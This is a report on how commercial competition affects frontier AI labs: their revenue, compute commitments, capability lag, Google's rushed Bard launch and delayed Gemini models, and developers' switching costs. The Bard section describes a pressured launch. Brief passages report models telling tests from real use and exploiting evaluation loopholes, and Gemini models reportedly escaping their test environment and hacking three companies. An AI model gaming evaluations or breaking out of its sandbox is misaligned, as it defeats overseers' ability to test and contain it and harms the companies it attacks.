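# Commercial pressure in the race between frontier AI labs: customers, staff and valuation when a lab falls behind

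## What it means for an AI lab to be six months behind

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best performance available at the time, and a frontier lab is a company that trains such models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, earn nearly all their income from frontier models, while Google and Meta train theirs inside much larger businesses. A lab's release lag is the time between a rival's release of a model and the lab's own release of one about as capable. A common worry is that competition makes labs careless. On this view, a lab that lags its rivals by months loses developers, researchers and enterprise value, and because it fears that loss, it releases its next model sooner and tests it less. Whether the worry is justified depends on how much a lab loses from a lag of, say, six months, and on how it responds.

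### How a frontier lab earns and spends

A lab sells access to the same model in several ways. Other companies connect their software to it through an API, a programming interface, and pay for what they use. Individuals and small teams pay monthly subscriptions for a chatbot or a coding tool. Large firms negotiate enterprise contracts, often through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Google that resells the model.

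Anthropic depends mainly on metered use. In its October 2026 IPO prospectus, it expected use-based revenue to remain the "substantial majority" of the total (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*). Five customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, and 48% of revenue came through cloud providers (ITPro, *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*). OpenAI grew mainly through subscriptions, which it said made up most of its revenue in late 2024 (Silicon UK, *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business*). It has since added advertising and a coding agent, Codex. Financial Express' *OpenAI's annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* credits Codex sales with much of the recent growth. ChatGPT still had about 100 million paying customers in November 2026, or 8.5%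 of its weekly users (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*, 2026).

A lab's mix of subscribers and pay-per-request customers matters when it falls behind. A ChatGPT subscriber may never notice that a rival's model has been better for two months, but a firm that pays by the request can switch to the rival the next day. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) point out in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract to stop them from switching.

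Computing power is a lab's largest cost, since the lab needs it both to train models and to run them for customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure. That was 55% of revenue, down from 201% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. The operating loss was $693 million, so all other costs, including staff, came to about $8 billion. OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. PYMNTS put OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at $10 billion and its operating loss at $10.9 billion, so it spent about two dollars for every dollar of revenue.

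Anthropic needs outside capital mainly to pay for future computing capacity, not to cover past losses. By June 2026 it had raised $141 billion and still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, as the blogger thezvi observed in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus. But a lab must book chips and data centres years before it knows how much its customers will use, and those customers can leave within weeks. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to $900.9 billion in November 2026, and it expected to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The full $900.9 billion equals about eleven years of revenue at October's rate. Anthropic can exit some of the deals, such as a lease with SpaceX that it can leave from 2027 on 90 days' notice, but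 it must pay for the rest whether or not it uses the capacity. Its stock market listing in November, together with a private placement, raised over $107 billion, as The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists among the main risks Anthropic's warning to investors that slower growth could strain its liquidity, because its revenue moves with use while many of its infrastructure costs do not.

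Revenue has already moved fast enough to reverse the order of the two companies. The usual measure is the run rate, which is recent revenue, typically a month's, scaled up to a year. As late as 2024, the contest looked like one between Google and OpenAI, with Anthropic among the smaller players, according to *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025). In early 2026, Anthropic's run rate rose from about $14 billion to over $19 billion within weeks, according to Bloomberg's sources in *Anthropic More Than Doubled Its Revenue to Nearly $20 Billion* (Small, 2026). The company soon announced a run rate above $30 billion, in a statement that appears in *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* (Asianet Newsable).

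The widely repeated figure of nearly $70 billion for OpenAI does not belong in the series. Axios reported it in late September, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026) passed it on, but the real figure was roughly $50 billion. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* explains that investors had taken the $40 billion reported in August and added 70% growth that OpenAI had told them about.

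Run rates in billions of dollars, with the origin of each figure:

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 5.5 (press, origin not given) | nearly 1 (unnamed sources) | Weber and Renbarger; Silicon UK |
| End of March 2025 | | 2 (unnamed sources) | Silicon UK |
| End of May 2025 | | 3 (unnamed sources) | Silicon UK |
| End of 2025 | over 20 (company) | about 9 (company) | Financial Express; Asianet Newsable |
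| Early March 2026 | | over 19 (unnamed sources) | Small |
| April 2026 | | over 30 (company) | Asianet Newsable |
| May 2026 | | over 47 (company) | Financial Express |
| End of July 2026 | | 65 (press) | Business Today |
| August 2026 | over 40 (unnamed sources) | | Financial Express |
| September 2026 | roughly 50 (press) | | Business Today |
| 31 October 2026 | | about 81 (company) | EconoTimes |

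The two companies calculate revenue differently, so the table is more reliable for tracking each company over time than for comparing the two. Even so, OpenAI's run rate was more than twice Anthropic's at the end of 2025 but well below Anthropic's by autumn 2026.

### From a lag to less testing

A lagging lab might lose the developers who build on its models, the researchers who make them, and the investors who set its valuation. For each group, it takes separate evidence to show that the lag drives people away and that fear of losing them makes the lab release sooner or test less. Either can be true without the other, since a lab may rush because of a fear that proves groundless, or lose many customers and still hold a model back.

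Measuring how developers respond when a lab falls behind requires dated spending or usage data from before and after a rival's release, with price changes separated from changes in quality. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, which cites the company's prospectus. This figure does not by itself show how much revenue a lab would lose by falling six months behind, because existing customers move to a lab's new model when it comes out, and some of their spending would have stayed on the old model without the release. The figure is better evidence of how short the payback window is, meaning the months in which a lab can charge frontier prices for a model and recover its training cost.

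The third quarter of 2026 comes closer to a test. Anthropic's quarterly growth dropped from about 145% to 45%, while OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50%. thezvi attributes the slowdown largely to a weak period in Anthropic's relative model quality, saying that people disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. But Astra reached customers only in September, so it can explain only part of the quarter. OpenAI had also cut prices fivefold in July, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* attributes its recovery to lower prices as well as new models. Anthropic still grew by 45%, which doesn't suggest that customers left en masse.

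If researchers leave because their lab has fallen behind, their departures should cluster after it does, and they should go to labs that are ahead for reasons beyond higher pay. Each departure could matter a good deal. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, or one for every $6.6 million of the past year's revenue, and it lists the possible loss of key staff among its risks, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported.

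For investors, the effect of falling behind is the change in a lab's valuation from before to after, minus the change for AI companies in general over the same weeks. For example, Yeni Şafak reported that Anthropic's valuation slid from $2 trillion in mid-August to roughly $1.5 trillion in late October as growth slowed, but doubts about spending across the whole sector were also growing that autumn.

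Showing that a lab rushed because it feared falling behind requires evidence that it moved up a release date or shortened or skipped a test. It also requires a record from the time, such as a memo, testimony or the wording of a changed safety policy, that ties the change to a rival. Without that record the inference is weak, because testing can also get shorter for innocent reasons such as better automation.

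Anthropic's own documents show at least that it has an incentive to release models quickly. In a draft of its prospectus, the company told investors that new models drive usage and revenue, so it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The same article reports that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, and that in a sample week in July it received 6% of the computing power Anthropic dedicated to AI research and development. In the filed version, Yeni Şafak reported, Anthropic said outright that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals that accept no such limits.

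A prospectus is weak evidence of conduct, though. Companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, as the IPO scholar Jay Ritter remarked in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and disclosing a temptation doesn't show that a company gave in to it. After the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment and said that the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. His promise is about as weak as the risk section as evidence of what the company does under pressure.

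There is some reason to expect that commercial pressure, if it has any effect, will affect testing. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. It also found that most risk management remains voluntary, although 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Careful testing therefore probably takes longer than it used to, and in most places a lab that is behind decides for itself whether to take that extra time.

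### Six months in capability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from dozens of benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The best score has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, so a lab six months behind scores about 7 to 8 points below the leader.

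For a buyer, a more tangible measure of a lab's lag than points on an index is the time horizon used by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Several estimates from 2026 put the doubling time of this measure at about four months, which means it grows about 2.8-fold in six months (2^1.5). If the leading model has a time horizon of eight hours, the model from a lab six months behind has one of a little under three hours.

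The leader also changes often. GPT-4 held the top of Epoch's index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus displaced it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median model led for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Only OpenAI's o1 led for longer than three months. Six months is enough for three or four changes at the top, though some of these may be a lab replacing its own best model. Buyers have adapted to this. Enterprise leaders told Axios for *AI's endless game of thrones* that their IT teams avoid long-term commitments to a model so that they can switch.

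A closed lab six months behind the frontier would also trail the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. Epoch AI found in May that these models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026; an earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. Based on the four-month average, the lab would be two months behind the best open-weight models.

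The lagging lab compares slightly better with open-weight models when the gap is measured in points. Epoch puts open-weight models 8 points behind the frontier, which is almost exactly where the lab stands. The two measures do not quite agree, since four months of progress at the usual pace yields only about 5 points. This is probably because the frontier advances in jumps, so months and points do not convert at the average rate over short periods. By either measure, the lab has no clear lead in general capability over a product its customers could host themselves.

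How much a six-month lag would hurt a lab depends on whether open models are good enough for paid work, and by the summer of 2026 they seemed to be. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) judged GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Yeni Şafak reported that open models processed more than half of the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in August, up from 13% in April, but that Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending. Developers there evidently send a great deal of work to cheap models and still pay well for the models they regard as the best. A lab whose closed model was six months behind would have to justify its price against the cheap ones.

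The four-month figure is an average over many benchmarks, and the gap varies widely between tasks. Two autumn 2026 results on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the open models' lag at six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In those areas, a closed lab six months behind would be level with the open models or just ahead. According to Epoch AI, Chinese developers, who make several of the strongest open models, have trailed the United States by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

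Public benchmarks may also overstate how good open models are. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap between open and closed models was almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. It cautions that outside hosting services may degrade the open models in private tests, which would inflate the gap. If the same factor applied to Epoch's estimate of four months, the true lag would be nearly eight months, and a closed lab six months behind would still be almost two months ahead of the best model its customers could download.

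## Google's late answer to ChatGPT

Google did much of the research behind today's chatbots, and by 2020 it had staff working on its own. But when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had no comparable product on the market. *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Insurance Journal, reports that some employees said the company was wary of putting such powerful technology into search and its other main products. A former employee blamed bureaucracy, saying engineers found it so hard to access Google's most advanced models that they often tried out ideas on other companies' models first. By these accounts, Google lagged partly out of caution, like Anthropic when it held back Claude in 2022, and partly because of bureaucracy that had little to do with safety.

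### From "code red" to Bard

In December 2022, Google's leaders declared a "code red" over the new competition and, employees said, became willing to take more risk. They thought the public would forgive a product's flaws if Google called it an "experiment". Google scores its products on several measures before release. At a meeting that month, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, reportedly told the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles that a score of 80 or 85% might be enough on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. Engineers still had to reach 100% on some other measures, such as child safety.

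Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. That month, an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed. In March, members of Gennai's team wrote in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Google opened Bard to the public soon afterwards, about four months after ChatGPT's launch.

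Bloomberg saw screenshots of an internal discussion in which one tester called Bard "a pathological liar", and another employee wrote that its suggestions for landing a plane would often have led to a crash. The evidence is weaker for the claims that Gennai overruled her team's evaluation and that safety and ethics staff were ordered not to get in the way of generative AI tools, because both come from unnamed people. Gennai replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. She disputes who decided, but her account confirms that the reviewers had raised risks and that Google's leaders knew of them when they went ahead. A Google spokesman said that responsible AI remained a top priority and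 that the company was still investing in the teams working on it.

The race with OpenAI gave Google's leaders a reason to override the company's ethics reviewers, who had had little power since well before ChatGPT. More than a dozen current and former employees named as a turning point the ousting, in the winter of 2020–21, of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led the ethical AI team. Google promised in 2021 to double its ethics staff, but its responsible AI team lost at least three people, including its head of governance and programs, in the company-wide layoffs in January 2023. Two employees said that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary outside Google Cloud.

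Even so, the episode is fairly strong evidence that fear of a rival can lead a lab to lower its standards for release. The change came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, and both the code red and Gennai's reported remarks link it to the need for speed. The risk was that a chatbot would give biased, false or harmful answers. Some people at Google thought the company had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors, but the research scientist El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi said he left in February 2023 because the company refused to address ethical problems directly.

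### The $100 billion day

On Wednesday 8 February, two days after the Bard announcement, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value. A promotional video had shown Bard crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of planets outside the solar system. The Conversation pointed out that the Very Large Telescope had taken them. *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* reported that the stock fell by as much as 9% during the day. ForkLog's *Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after a chatbot error* reported that it closed at $99.37. Alphabet has more than 12 billion shares, so at that price a $100 billion loss is between 7% and 8% of the company's value, somewhat less than the 9% low or the "nearly a tenth" in The Conversation.

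The $100 billion one-day fall in Alphabet's market value shows how far that day's news changed investors' expectations, not the full effect of Google's lag. ChatGPT had been out for ten weeks, and it was widely known that Google had not yet answered it, but Alphabet's stock had still risen 15% since the start of the year. The news on 8 February was the error and a company event that, as Coulter and Bensinger put it, "failed to dazzle". Meanwhile, Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, was announcing that it would build ChatGPT into its search engine and office software, and its shares rose 3%.

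The fall in the share price doesn't show which of these causes was responsible. Investors may have taken the error as a sign that Google's technology was behind, in which case some of the loss was due to the lag. They may also have been reacting to Google's haste in showing the product. A lab that wanted to avoid such a loss would have had as much reason to recheck its demonstration as to hold it sooner.

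The stock later recovered. It reached a record of $402.62 on 13 May 2026, according to the German investor site AktienCheck's *Alphabet Aktie* (2026). That was about four times its close on the day of the fall.

### Recovery and a second delay

Google had caught up long before that record. By late 2024 it was OpenAI's main rival, and its release of Gemini 3 in November 2025 alarmed OpenAI in turn. Google's Gemini app had about 650 million users that autumn, judging by the headline of Rijo (2026), *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

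Then Google fell behind again. On 19 May 2026, six days after the share price record, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told developers that Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June. He repeated the forecast to investors on 3 June, according to a shareholder's complaint that is the source for both statements and is summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Lawsuit Says Company Misled Investors About Gemini 3.5 Pro Launch* (2026). Bloomberg reported on 16 July that the model was months behind schedule. During the delay, Demis Hassabis stepped aside as head of Google's AI lab, DeepMind, and several Gemini leaders left the company. On 30 September, Google announced a different flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, and confirmed that it had dropped 3.5 Pro, according to The Business Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*.

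Argon matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the composite index of Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. Astra had reached customers in September, and Argon became available to developers and businesses in the first half of October, according to Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google therefore released Argon little more than a month after Astra. It was further behind its own schedule, since customers who expected a new flagship in June had to wait until October.

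The complaint alleges that Google held 3.5 Pro back because of "disappointing training results", a claim no court has tested. If the claim is true, Google was late because the model was weak, so the episode shows how falling behind hurts a lab but is not evidence about the effects of caution.

Google does not seem to have lost many customers over the summer. Some were unhappy, including a developer who asked on a forum in mid-September whether Google had killed its "enterprise workhorse model", according to *Gemini 4 Argon is for cyber defenders only*. But Rijo reports that traffic through Google's API rose 40% in three months, to nearly 32 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a minute. By then Google had begun promoting its models' low cost more than their capabilities, so the rise in traffic doesn't show that it kept the best-paying work. When Argon arrived, developers'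 use of it grew three and a half times faster in the first week than their use of Gemini 3 had, Pichai said in The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. Price may have helped here too, since Argon's introductory rates per token were a fifth of Astra's. By late October the Gemini app had passed 1 billion users, although the year of growth behind that figure also included the launch of Gemini 3.

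Google Cloud grew faster still, with revenue of $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 103% from a year earlier. Its operating income roughly tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). This growth is weak evidence of demand for Gemini, because Google Cloud also sells computing capacity and Google's own chips. Its chip customers include Anthropic, as AktienCheck's *Alphabet Aktienanalyse* (2026) notes, so some of the money developers spend on Claude instead of Gemini may still reach Google.

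Alphabet's share price fell a long way during these months, but mostly for reasons other than Google's lag. On 29 October the shares dropped 12.6% to $283.82, which wiped out about $500 billion, the largest one-day loss in the company's history, according to Financial Express' *$500 bn wiped out* (2026). Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026) reports that four out of five stocks in the S&P 500 rose that day, so the general market can't explain the drop. The lag doesn't explain it well either, because Google had launched Gemini 4 Carbon only the day before, and it took first place on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Infobae's *Gemini superó los 1.000 millones de usuarios* (2026). Investors were worried about slower growth in search advertising and the cost of data centres.

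Alphabet's stock fell further in November, to $260.69, according to AktienCheck's *Alphabet-Aktie zieht die Wall Street nach oben* (2026). It then jumped 7.35% on 30 November, when the Nasdaq-100 rose only 1.27%. AktienCheck attributes the jump partly to an investment bank's finding that Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, put it back at the front of the AI race, and also to signs of Google's demand for computing power and a general return to AI stocks. Investors evidently care whether Google has a leading model. But even after the jump, and with a model the bank considered good enough to lead, Alphabet's stock was about 27% below its May record.

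Google released its 2026 models more carefully than it had released Bard. It gave Argon first to selected cybersecurity partners and took part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release. It restricted Carbon similarly and set no date for public release. This is only modest evidence against the idea that a late lab always drops its precautions, because Argon went on general sale within about two weeks of its announcement, and staged access doesn't show how thoroughly Google had tested the model. Google also had a new reason to be careful, since Engadget mentions a Wall Street Journal report from September that Gemini models had escaped their testing environment and hacked three companies.

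### How Google could afford to be late

Google's main protection was search advertising, which brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about six times OpenAI's entire revenue. Alphabet as a whole made an operating profit of $40.6 billion while OpenAI was losing money. For OpenAI or Anthropic, every month of delay leaves a model less time to earn back its cost, but Google's advertisers kept paying whether or not Gemini 3.5 Pro came out.

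This income didn't cover all of Google's spending on AI. Alphabet invested $51.4 billion in the quarter, $9.1 billion more than its businesses generated in cash. It issued $28.7 billion of debt and raised $12.4 billion by selling shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Still, a company with large profits can choose how much to borrow and when, whereas a lab that runs at a loss has to raise money from investors who compare its latest model with its rivals'.

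Google's own chips, called TPUs, make it less dependent on Nvidia and give it something to sell to rival labs. They do not meet all its needs, however, and Google rents about 110,000 graphics processors from SpaceX for roughly $920 million a month, according to AktienCheck. While Google was failing to deliver Gemini 3.5 Pro, it was also profiting on paper from the success of Anthropic, a rival it partly owns. Alphabet recorded a gain of $99 billion on its shareholdings in the second quarter of 2026, mainly from SpaceX and Anthropic, Infobae reported.

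Distribution also helped. Google can put a new model into a search engine that people already use, through AI Overviews and AI Mode, while a start-up has to persuade them to open a new app. But Google pays for some of this reach, and in the third quarter about $16.4 billion of its $127.6 billion in revenue went to distribution partners. Those partners can also leave. In 2023 Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Microsoft's Bing as the search engine on its devices.

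AI may now be weakening the business that protected Google. Growth in search advertising slowed from 17% in the second quarter of 2026 to 12% in the third, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet Shares Extend Decline To 13.7%, Biggest Drop On Record*. Pichai responded that the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. Alphabet's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, mainly blamed exchange rates and conditions in retail and media, as International Business Times' *Alphabet Stock Plunges 13% in Worst Day Since IPO* (2026) reported, but he also said that Google was earning less from searches in AI Mode. If that continues, Google will have less protection from its search business the next time a flagship model is late.

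## How developers switch between coding models, and what holds them

Unlike Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have no search business to support them when a model is late. Their best customers are software teams, which can try two models on the same task in an afternoon. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), a letter by the lead economist of the corporate card company Ramp, reports that engineering departments accounted for 72% of the AI spending Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026. A lab's losses from falling behind therefore depend largely on these teams' switching cost, which is the money, work and risk involved in moving to another model provider. A customer is locked in when that cost exceeds the gain from a better rival product.

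### What ties a team to one model

Developers refine their prompts by trial and error with a particular model and write tests to catch the mistakes it tends to make. A different model misinterprets some of the prompts and makes different mistakes. On the forum Hacker News, a developer posting as mike_hearn described adding Grok 4 Fast to a personal coding agent that had run on GPT-5. The new model misinterpreted parts of the prompts, some of the tools needed reworking, and the results were still worse. Another commenter, raw_anon_1111, reaches models through Amazon's Bedrock service and changes them with one configuration setting. Both accounts can be true, because a developer can quickly send requests to another model but may need longer to get equally good work from it.

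Agent tools also make switching harder. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are programs that break a large project into tasks and pass them to a model. A team that leaves Claude Code for Codex has to learn a new tool as well as a new model, connect the tool to its own systems, and rebuild any automated jobs.

VKTR lists memory and personalisation among the things that keep customers with an AI provider, because an assistant becomes more useful as it learns about them. This effect is weaker in coding, because much of what a coding agent needs to know is in the code itself or in text files of instructions, and a rival's agent can read both.

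In large companies, security staff usually have to approve a provider before anyone may send it source code. Approval takes time and favours the company's existing suppliers. In a survey of 100 executives at large companies, 65% preferred established suppliers' products where they existed, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler purchasing (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*). But this barrier largely disappears once a company has approved several providers, and 81% of the companies surveyed were already testing or using at least three model families.

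Spending commitments seem to bind customers very little, though a company that has committed a certain sum to one lab has less reason to leave before the money runs out. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reports that businesses that had signed or seen such contracts said the customer has the stronger negotiating position. The contracts are rarely based on unusually high spending, and when they are, the labs offer discounts in return.

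Habit may keep developers with a coding model more than contracts do. Engineers at Google DeepMind prefer Claude to Google's own tools, and several reportedly threatened to leave if the company forced them to switch, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). If engineers at a lab with its own frontier models resist switching, developers elsewhere probably won't welcome a change of tools just because a new model leads a benchmark.

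### What makes leaving easier

Many providers accept requests in the same format, so a program written for one model can often call another with few changes. Routing services put many models behind a single API and a single bill. OpenRouter is the best known, and Ramp launched its own, Router, in August 2026, according to Renascence's *Ramp Router* (2026). Cloud providers offer a similar service to their existing customers. Axios reported that Amazon expanded access to OpenAI's models on Bedrock in the spring of 2026, despite being an early investor in Anthropic.

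Coding tools from independent companies let developers choose between models from different labs. In Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, a user can switch from Claude to GPT without leaving the editor.

Developers can also subscribe to two labs at once. The programmer Simon Willison has a $100-a-month plan with each of Anthropic and OpenAI (*I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison 2026). Such a customer has almost no switching cost. A lab that falls behind keeps his subscription but may lose most of his work.

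### How long a lead must last

A developer should switch when the monthly gain from the better model (*g*), multiplied by the number of months it is expected to stay better (*T*), exceeds the switching cost (*S*), or *g × T > S*.

A hypothetical team that would gain $1,000 a month from a rival's model, through better work or lower bills, and would have to spend $3,000 to switch would break even after three months. A seven-week lead would be worth about $1,600, too little to justify switching, while a six-month lead would be worth $6,000, enough to make the team leave. A lab with many customers like this one could fall two months behind without losing any of them, but it could lose them all if they came to expect a four-month lag.

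Whether a customer switches depends on how long it expects the rival's lead to last. The median leader on Epoch AI's index has held the top spot for about seven weeks, so a buyer who knows the market has good reason to wait for its current supplier's next release. A lab that falls behind can benefit from this patience if customers believe its next model is close and will be good.

Teams that spend heavily probably need less of a lead to justify switching, because approving a provider and rewriting shared prompts takes much the same work whatever the volume. If a larger team would gain $10,000 a month and switching would cost it only $9,000, it would break even in under four weeks. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses account for 80% of what Ramp's customers spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. If the biggest spenders are also the quickest to move, a lab can lose a lot of revenue while keeping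 most of its customers.

The rule also explains why a lab can catch up without winning customers back. When the two models are equally good again, the smaller team gains nothing by returning, so it stays with its new supplier. To bring the team back, the old supplier needs a lead of more than three months or a lower price. If switching cost $500, the same team would break even in about two weeks and would switch almost every time a different lab took the lead.

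### Retention on OpenRouter

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), the largest public study of model use, analysed over 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, mainly from November 2024 to November 2025. The data included the model, time and token count of each request, but not its text. The study's authors work for OpenRouter, which sells access to many models, and for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in OpenAI.

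One study grouped users by the month in which they started using a model and counted how many were still active in later months. Most groups shrank fast. Among those that lasted best, people who began using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, about 40% were still active in the fifth month. Later groups did much worse. For GPT-4o mini, only the group from its launch month, July 2024, stayed in large numbers. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick never had a group that did.

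Aubakirova and colleagues describe a "glass slipper" effect. Sometimes a new model is the first to do a particular job well enough. Developers who had been waiting for it build their systems around it and have little reason to rebuild them when a slightly better model comes out. Once several models can do the job, developers who arrive later have less reason to commit to any of them. If this is right, a lab that releases six months after a rival loses its chance at the most loyal customers, and matching the rival's model later won't bring them over.

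The retention figures are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. Early users may be more committed than later ones. Even in the best groups, about 60% of users were no longer active by the fifth month. The charts follow individual models, so someone who upgraded from Claude Sonnet 4 to a newer Claude counts as lost even though Anthropic kept the customer. Some users of the Chinese lab DeepSeek's models left and then came back, which suggests that they had found it easy to try the alternatives.

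OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service built for switching, so they should be freer to move than most developers, yet many use a single model. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of the marketplace, described using several models at once as common among apps. But *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which uses OpenRouter data up to April 2026, found that only 35.8% of applications used two or more models in the latest month. Some of the single-model applications are doubtless small projects with no need for a second model, and an application can use one model at a time and still replace it often.

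Fradkin also found that new models gain users quickly and that their usage levels off within weeks. Some releases mostly take users from competing models, while others mostly bring in new ones. A rival's successful launch therefore doesn't necessarily take much existing business from the lagging lab, although it may slow the lab's growth.

Low prices alone seem to do little to attract developers. Across the models on OpenRouter, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use, and Claude was heavily used despite its high price. But this compares different models, and better models tend to cost more, so it doesn't show how many customers a lab would gain by cutting the price of an existing model.

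### Surveys paid for by investors

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested heavily in Anthropic, has published the most quoted estimates of market share among businesses. In 2024 it put OpenAI's share at 34%, down from 50% a year earlier, while Anthropic's had doubled from 12% to 24%. This was partly because some companies moved from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it became the best model, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2024). Menlo Ventures (2025) reported that by mid-2025 Anthropic led with 32%, ahead of OpenAI with 25% and Google with 20%. These are shares of AI use in working products, not of spending. They come from 150 technical decision-makers at large companies and start-ups, according to TechBriefly (2025).

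The same mid-2025 survey found that switching was rare, at 11%, as BigDATAwire reported. OpenAI could still lose its lead because the market was growing so fast. Menlo estimated that businesses' spending on language models rose from $3.5 billion in November 2024 to $8.4 billion by mid-2025. A lab that started with 34% of that spending and kept every customer at the same spending, but won no new business, would have seen its share fall to about 14%.

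Wang and colleagues, who work at a16z, instead found OpenAI ahead in January 2026. In their survey, 78% of large companies had OpenAI's models in production and 44% had Anthropic's, and OpenAI received about 56% of the spending. Both Menlo, which has invested in Anthropic, and a16z, which has invested in OpenAI, therefore found their own investment ahead. This may reflect bias, but the samples also differed. The a16z survey covered only companies with at least $500 million in revenue and left out AI coding start-ups, where Claude was strong, whereas Menlo's included start-ups. Wang and colleagues disclose their investment and checked their results against data on about 1,000 companies from the research firm YipitData, which put OpenAI around 85% and Anthropic near 55%. But their respondents were not a random sample.

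In the a16z survey, Anthropic led in software development, and executives credited the rapid improvement of its models since the second half of 2024. About 75% of Anthropic's customers had Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, then its newest models, in production. Only 46% of OpenAI's customers had adopted GPT-5.2, which was less than two months old, and many still used older models because they worked "well enough". Wang and colleagues conclude that switching costs are rising, which would help OpenAI as the early supplier. Their findings also suggest that OpenAI kept its customers best in jobs such as customer support, where companies had less need for the newest model.

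### Anthropic's gains and OpenAI's recovery

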